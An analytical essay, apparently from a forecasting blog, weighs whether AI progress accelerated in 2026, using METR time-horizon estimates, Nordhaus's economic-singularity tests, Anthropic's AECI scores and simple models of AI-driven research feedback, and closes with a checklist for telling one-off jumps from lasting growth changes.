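METR's time horizons are the most closely watched test of whether AI progress has sped up. The figures below come from two forum posts (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* and *METR Time Horizons*), from the blogger akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, and from the writer Dror Poleg. All are METR's estimates except the last figure, which is the blogger's own.

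| Models included | When estimated | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | Before February 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| All since 2019 | With data to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8-fold |
| Since 2023, older set of tasks | Before January 2026 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | With data to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |
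| 2024 and 2025 | January 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2025 only | January 2026 | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| Last six months | 20 February 2026 | 45.5 days | 260-fold |

The shorter doubling times in the table's more recent windows may not mean that growth has sped up. All the windows end in 2025 or 2026, so they share their latest models, and one high reading at the end shortens every doubling time, with the largest effect on the most recent windows. For example, suppose a quantity doubles steadily every seven months and is measured every two months, but the final reading is twice as high as it should be. A four-year window then gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, a two-year window gives 6.3 and a ten-month window gives 4.7. Because of that one bad measurement, the estimates suggest that growth is accelerating when its rate is constant.

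The six-month figure in the last row probably has this problem. It dates from the day METR added its first, very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing periods that do not overlap avoids the problem. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

### What a new set of tasks does to the trend

In January 2026 METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models. With the new set, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model at the time, rose only slightly, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making growth 26% faster, although no new model had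 come out.

The new tasks may well give the better estimate, since the old ones had trouble separating the strongest models. But the difference between 165 and 131 days doesn't show that growth sped up. Neither does the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on the longer suite METR introduced in November 2026. The earlier estimate was 129 days (4.2 months), so the gap between the two suites is smaller than the one the January change produced by itself. A fair comparison needs the same models tested on both sets of tasks, or a fit that covers both periods with one set.

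### Has the METR trend passed the test?

In its first report, in March 2025, METR said that growth might have sped up, with horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024. That estimate was based on six models. The evidence was about as strong as in the worked example above, so METR was right to treat the faster rate as speculative.

The claim then had a date, so it could be tested on later models without a new search. Most of the models in the "2025 only" row came out after the report, and their doubling time of about three months is at the fast end of METR's range. Their task lengths are also beyond the easy range that Nguyen and Fithian identified.

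An independent analyst on the forum LessWrong tested for the bend more formally, using only METR's record-setting models. The analyst fitted a straight line and a line with one breakpoint to the logarithm of the horizon, and the line with the breakpoint had the better BIC. The analyst then refitted both lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. The median estimate for the date of the bend was late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between February and May of that year, but the earliest 5% put the bend at the start of 2023 or before.

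The existence of a bend is better established than its date. A commenter who had worked on such fits for years warned that the estimated location of a bend is often unstable, especially when the slopes before and after it are close. The date matters for identifying the cause. OpenAI's first reasoning model, for example, came out in September 2024, several months after most of the estimated dates.

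Another commenter objected that there is no special reason to rely on BIC here, and suggested starting from one's own odds, such as 4 to 1 in favor of the straight line, and updating them on the data. BIC can approximate this update, since a 6-point lead for the bend multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. That would turn odds of 4 to 1 against a bend into 5 to 1 in favor. It would raise a 5% chance of a change, as in the earlier example of takeoff announcements, to about 50%.

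The horizon at 80% success is a useful check on the 50% horizon because it is shorter and so depends less on the longest tasks, which are scarce. METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But a reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation after GPT-4 in the 80% chart, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. Another noted that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon drew attention, lies on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. If they are right, part of the apparent speed-up at 50% in early 2026 was measurement noise.

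Two forecasts from early 2026 can now be checked against most of a year of results. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027, once developers could no longer increase their spending on trial-and-error training so quickly. METR's November figure of 3.6 months does not show that slowdown. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised her middle estimate to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already close to the lower figure in May, but it was too uncertain to rule out the slower trend by itself.

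The evidence for a faster rate on METR's kind of task is strong. The date of the change was proposed early, later models fit it, and ECI changed in a similar way. The new rate itself is much less certain, and the estimates are consistent with a doubling time between three and a little over four months.

### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

Faster progress on software tasks need not mean faster economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defined the "singularity" as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. He asked what early signs of it would appear in national statistics and tested US data for them.

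In his model, output comes from labor and from information capital, such as computers and software, which improves every year:

growth of output = α · (improvement of capital + growth of its quantity) + (1 − α) · growth of labor

In a competitive economy, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Whether it rises or falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper, so α rises toward 1 and the slow-growing labor term drops out. Growth then keeps accelerating because part of the output is invested in more capital. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls toward zero, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops affecting overall growth.

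Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and it passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%.

He derived six tests from the model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, keeps three of the six and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators.

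| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, possibly higher in recent years | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate on time |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong evidence |
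| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly from 1960 | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mostly in intellectual property | Positive | Strong evidence for software and research, mild for equipment |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | No broad sign of them | Negative | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

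Nordhaus also checked consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, the economy would shift toward its most dynamic industries and grow faster. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". For the two positive tests, he extended the trends forward and found that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would need more than a century. These dates are the weakest part of the paper, because the approach to a singularity accelerates in his own model and a straight-line extension assumes no acceleration. He himself called the exercise "primitive". In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that he relied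 on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change.

The dropped tests also weaken Nordhaus's verdict a little. The Stanford researchers argue that the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall in an economy that runs on self-reproducing capital, because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Nordhaus had counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity.

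The Stanford researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of their 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The two strong results are not evidence of a speed-up, because the researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level, allowing for normal fluctuations, rather than with a continuation of its earlier trend. They chose this baseline because they count a persistent trend toward more capital as a sign of transformation. A series that has climbed at the same pace for decades will therefore eventually count as strong evidence, and the researchers' notes on both strong indicators describe a historical upward trend that continued.

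Some positive results would also occur by chance. An indicator counts as mild or strong evidence if it falls in the top fifth of its simulated range, so 12 indicators would produce two or three positive results on average even if nothing had changed. The three indicators that measure a speed-up directly were all neutral in July 2026. They are the growth rates of output, output per hour of work, and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain).

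## Telling a lasting change from a one-off jump, and finding its cause

After a one-off jump, or level shift, a series returns to its old growth rate from a higher level, whereas after a slope change it keeps growing faster and the gap to the old trend widens. The two changes can look the same for several months, but they lead to very different long-run forecasts.

### What a single reading can show

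Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, AECI, probably with more programming and agent tasks. Until late 2025 its best models gained roughly 15 points a year on this scale. Suppose the scores then either jump once by 6 points and keep rising at the old pace, or their pace doubles to 30 points a year.

| Months later | Gain at the old pace | Gain with a 6-point jump | Gain at double the pace | Difference between the last two |
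|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 12.25 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 9 |

A score on Epoch's index has a margin of error of around three points, so one model released five or six months later isn't enough to tell whether the change was lasting or a one-off jump. After a year the two cases differ by 9 points, which is easy to see.

Comparing two readings that both come after the change works better. Between month 5 and month 12, the series that jumped gains 8.75 points and the series that doubled its pace gains 17.5. The errors of the two readings combine to about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so a difference of nearly nine points is usually enough to tell the two series apart.

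### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The new model's AECI score was well above the line through earlier Claude models' scores. Anthropic measured the change with a slope ratio, the growth rate after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it. The ratio was 1.86 with one breakpoint and 4.28 with another.

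A single model after the break will always give a range like this. If the model is 6 points above an old line of 15 points a year, and the faster growth began T years before the model came out, then

slope ratio = 1 + 6 / (15T)

A breakpoint six months before the release gives a ratio of 1.8, and one six weeks before gives about 4.5. The ratio grows as the breakpoint moves closer to the release, and a jump on the release date would make it infinite. Neither of Anthropic's figures was wrong, but the data showed little more than that one model was far above the line.

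Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend line. This is consistent with the jump being specific to one unusually large model, but it is weak evidence against a speed-up because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller and cheaper class than Mythos Preview.

### Todd's predictions

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the Mythos result before METR had measured the model. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic could have raised training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was probably about five times as large. AI could have learned general skills for long tasks, which would speed up progress on all such tasks. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were now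 progressing three times as fast.

Todd thought the fluke and the large training run were the most plausible explanations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly argues that if training compute was above trend, the jump may be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace.

Todd also listed what to watch over the following three months, so his claims can be checked.

- Would the next one or two big releases also be above trend on ECI? At first they were not. Opus 4.7 was on the old line, and Fable 5 in June was only 1.4 points above the line through earlier reasoning models. Fable 5.2 in November was clearly above it: Epoch's score was 173, according to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, and the line predicted about 167.
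- Where would Mythos Preview fall on METR's time horizon? Todd expected about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%, and considered the 80% figure the key one. METR's imprecise estimate in May, 16 hours or more at 50%, fits Todd's 40 hours and also the old trend, which implied about 17.
- Would there be better estimates of how much AI helps researchers? There were, in METR's assessment of November.
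- Would Anthropic's revenue keep growing at its faster rate, and would the price of computing keep rising?

The revenue and price tests could not have settled the matter, whatever their results. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the sum of two steady exponentials always speeds up as the faster one makes up more of the total. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

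Computing prices had normally fallen by about 30% a year, and then rose by 30% in four months. A rise shows that demand for chips has grown faster than supply. That could result from one very useful model as easily as from a lasting change in the pace of research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

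METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, on which scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. On the public evidence alone, the speed-up could therefore be very small.

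When the fit included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Brinsa adds that slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the ratio.

METR judged the cause without measuring it, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

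The public cannot check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question. Anthropic had a commercial reason for the redactions, since the details could help competitors. It also had an interest in the result, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress.

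In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Unlike Kurzweil's knee, this threshold is a number set in advance. But the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing.

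### A jump, a steeper line, or both

METR rejected the idea that Anthropic's scores had made only a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that scores jumped at Mythos and the rate of improvement otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

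Forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fits quite well. In one version, scores jump at Mythos and then rise at 1.63 times the earlier slope. In another, the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to allow for the time a new model needs to affect research, and the ratio is 1.69. If this mixture is right, METR's method counted part of the jump as slope. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

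Anthropic's AECI scores, published a month later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), allow a check. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.1 174.6 in August and Fable 5.2 179.4 in November. All three came out after the Mythos jump, so the jump did not contribute to the differences between their scores. The scores rose 9.5 points in about five months, or 23 points a year.

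At the old pace, the score would have risen 6.25 points over those five months, and at double that pace, 12.5. The actual gain was almost exactly halfway between the two, or about 1.5 times the old pace. If AECI has the same three-point margin as Epoch's index, the gain could have been about 5 to 14 points, a range that includes both the old pace and the doubled one. Epoch's own scores rose 10.5 points, from 162.5 for Fable 5 to 173 for Fable 5.2. The public models' scores therefore suggest a faster pace after the jump, but they don't establish that it doubled.

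Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. METR had finished its data collection before the November model, so that score is a small out-of-sample test. Starting from the September score, the old pace of 15 points a year gives a November forecast of about 184.3, and METR's new pace of about 29 points a year gives 186.6. The actual score is close to the faster forecast, but the two forecasts differ by less than the margin of error.

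Comments on a post in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) show how easily people read such a score as a new surprise. Lifland noted that the November model was ahead of Fable 5.2 by about as much as Opus 5.5 had been ahead of Opus 5. Another user replied that this was on trend, since the earlier pace already implied about 185 by mid-November. A third warned that the scores may not be comparable with older ones, because a company document gives 177.12 for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. That difference of 2.3 points equals nearly two months of progress at the old pace, so a slope computed from AECI should use scores from a single document.

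Inconsistent dates can mislead in the same way. Companies use new models internally before they release them. Suppose a chart dates older models by their release and the newest ones by their first internal use, three months earlier. Even if scores rose at a constant 15 points a year, the newest models would appear 3.75 points above the earlier trend.

### Whether Anthropic only caught up

The most interesting objection to METR's reading concerns what caused the slope change, not whether it happened. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the leading ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up was in OpenAI's scores; the rate of increase in Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

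Each company thus sped up once, at a different date, and the industry is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speedup to help from AI agents, because agents were too weak then. OpenAI sped up because it began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at large scale to teach models to reason. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause, and that Anthropic would have reached this stage later.

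Kaplan's published data support part of this. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise scores a great deal without any improvement in pretraining.

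But reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the progress of 2026. Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, but fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November and 0.225 for the unreleased November model. Late reinforcement learning may have started the speed-up and something else may have continued it. That would fit METR's view that the causes changed between late 2025 and October 2026.

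The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up even more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one breakpoint to the logarithm of perplexity, a version of the same measure. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis. An input to AI progress can therefore have a sharp breakpoint while the trend in the result barely changes. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the figure may overstate how much its models improved at predicting text in general.

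### How a growth rate can depend on the level reached

Most causes of faster growth come from outside the quantity that is growing, such as a company hiring more people or buying more chips. For growth to keep speeding up after a takeoff point, the growth rate has to rise because the quantity itself has risen. This could happen with AI if AI helps with the research that improves it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor. More labor adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing for experiments. More effort produces better AI. The loop can be written as a formula. Let A be a level of capability that doubles with every fixed gain in ECI, so that a steady rise in ECI is exponential growth in A. Keep the amount of computing fixed, and suppose that

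- research labor grows in proportion to A^λ,
- research effort grows in proportion to labor^α,
- the growth rate of A is proportional to effort divided by A^β, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work.

Substituting each step into the next gives

growth rate of A = k · A^(λα − β)

where k is a constant. If λα equals β, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential, with no takeoff. If λα is larger, growth speeds up as A rises. If it is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth fades.

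Small differences in α, β and λ determine whether doublings speed up or slow down. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. With λ = 1, doublings take equal time. With λ = 1.5, the exponent is 0.25 and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the formula reaches infinity after about 25 months. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. Nobody can measure these exponents accurately enough today to say which of these cases applies to AI research.

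The exponents can also change. AI might add labor faster and faster until researchers run short of computing for experiments, at which point α drops. The curve would start out close to exponential, become superexponential, and then level off. The infinite growth in the formula also never happens because, as Ord points out, each trip round a loop takes some minimum time.

### A boost that does not grow

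AI can make research faster without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a company's staff and computing grow just fast enough to keep A doubling every seven months, with β = 0.5 as before. Then a new AI tool quadruples each researcher's labor but never improves. With α = 0.5, research effort doubles, and so does the growth rate of A.

The doubled rate doesn't last, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster. In this model, growth is 1.5 times the old rate after eight months, 1.4 times after a year and 1.2 times after two years. Eventually, A is four times as high as it would have been and is growing at the old rate. The tool has produced a level shift spread over several years, but for most of the first year it would look like a lasting change in slope.

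If AI causes a faster pace of progress, and the pace holds for several years, AI's help must keep increasing. Cotra (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to supply an ever larger multiple of their labor to keep progress at twice the old rate.

### How much help from AI a doubling implies

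Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, calculated how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace. AI capability improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. Let s be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and u the factor by which AI multiplies research labor. If labor and experiment computing matter equally, then α is one half, and

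overall pace = (1 − s) + s · √u

For the overall pace to double, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast if s is between two thirds and one half. That takes 6 to 9 times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra puts the labor multiple at 4 to 9 for the start of the speed-up, and at perhaps 10 today because discoveries have since become harder.

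Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but the figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answers and question framing. Earlier METR research also showed that people judge such gains badly. Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.

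The same formula helps answer Todd's earlier question. In spring, Anthropic's researchers thought Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times. A fourfold gain implies overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and a 1.6-fold gain implies less than 1.2 times. Both are well below the threefold pace that Mythos Preview seemed to show, so most of that result needed another explanation.

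Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project built on METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), estimating that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about METR's factor of 2 raised to the power of 0.8, for the 80% share. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. All of them now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff at some point in 2027.

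These forecasts start from METR's figures, so they aren't independent evidence that growth has sped up. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not find surprising, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also depends on how the speed-up reached its current level. When they required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, it gave later dates, because the recent rise was then less steep than in most of its runs.

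### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

Davidson separates two conclusions that people often confuse. He thinks the evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected has become much stronger, since a higher pace of progress is enough for this, whatever its cause. He has become only moderately more confident that progress will keep speeding up once AI does the research, even with a fixed amount of computing, which requires λα to be larger than β.

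In the loop's first step, from capability to useful labor, a moderate rise in ECI brought a large rise in labor, so this step is much stronger than he had thought. The second step, from labor to research effort, is a little stronger than he had thought, because progress has already sped up without computing becoming a severe limit. This rules out the view that extra labor is almost useless unless computing grows equally fast, but computing could still become the limit later. He sees only slight new evidence about the last step, from effort to capability.

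The main contrary evidence on the limits of labor comes from OpenAI. The forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents has grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor have risen about as steeply, while experiments per researcher have nearly leveled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a doubling caused by AI at one company should also be visible at the other. The objection is reasonable, and a shortage of computing would keep experiment numbers flat. But researchers might also be running better experiments instead of more, which would not show up in a count. Naam's short real-work horizons at OpenAI raise similar doubts about how far the gains carry over from tests.

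Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that the faster pace can last that long, but Anthropic redacted the details METR gave about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

### Causes that run out

Many causes raise growth for a few years and then stop, which puts them between a single jump and a self-sustaining loop. We can call this borrowed growth, because it depends on an input growing faster than it can sustain.

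The clearest case of a one-off jump is a rise in the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. If the share rises from 5% to 80%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 16-fold on top of the growth in total compute. After that, it can only grow as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast of a slowdown on this reasoning. METR's Kinniment and colleagues found no slowdown by November, so either the share still had room to grow or other causes had taken over. dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again.

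Spending on AI agents also has limits. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million per working year. Hiring is limited too, because the number of experienced researchers grows slowly.

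Training compute would be another such cause if Mythos Preview owed its score to one very large run. Two pieces of evidence make compute less likely to explain the whole of 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Mythos Preview may not be among those models, so a large one-off run could still explain part of the jump in April.

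Growth from catching up is also temporary. A smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs, and dprkay suggests that this is why Opus models have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If these rates continued, the two lines would soon meet, and the smaller models could no longer improve by catching up.

Anthropic has deliberately delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, which will also affect the next readings. At 29 points a year, six weeks of growth is 3.3 points, about the margin of error on one score. If the first model of 2027 scores a few points below the trend line, the delay alone could explain it, so the low score would not show that the faster growth had ended.

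### Checklist

| | What growth does | Possible causes | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | The old rate resumes from a higher level | One very large training run, a new set of test tasks | The readings after the jump, fitted on their own, rise at the old rate |
| Borrowed growth | Growth is faster for a time, then falls back | A rising share of compute for reinforcement learning, a hiring wave, spending on AI agents, catching up with a rival, an AI tool that stops improving | Some input grows faster than its limit allows, and progress slows when that input stops doing so |
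| Feedback | The rate holds or rises as capability rises | AI that does a growing part of AI research | The faster pace lasts after staff, compute and spending return to their old growth rates, and other developers speed up when they reach the same capability, whatever the date |

To use the checklist:

1. Take all scores from one version of the measure, and date every model the same way.
2. Leave out the reading that prompted the claim, and calculate the growth rate from later readings only.
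3. Repeat the calculation for each developer separately, because a change of leader can bend the combined line.
4. List the inputs that grew unusually fast, and work out how many more times each could double.
5. Write down what growth rate each explanation predicts for a year from now, and the size of the measurement error. If the predictions differ by less than that error, choose a later date.
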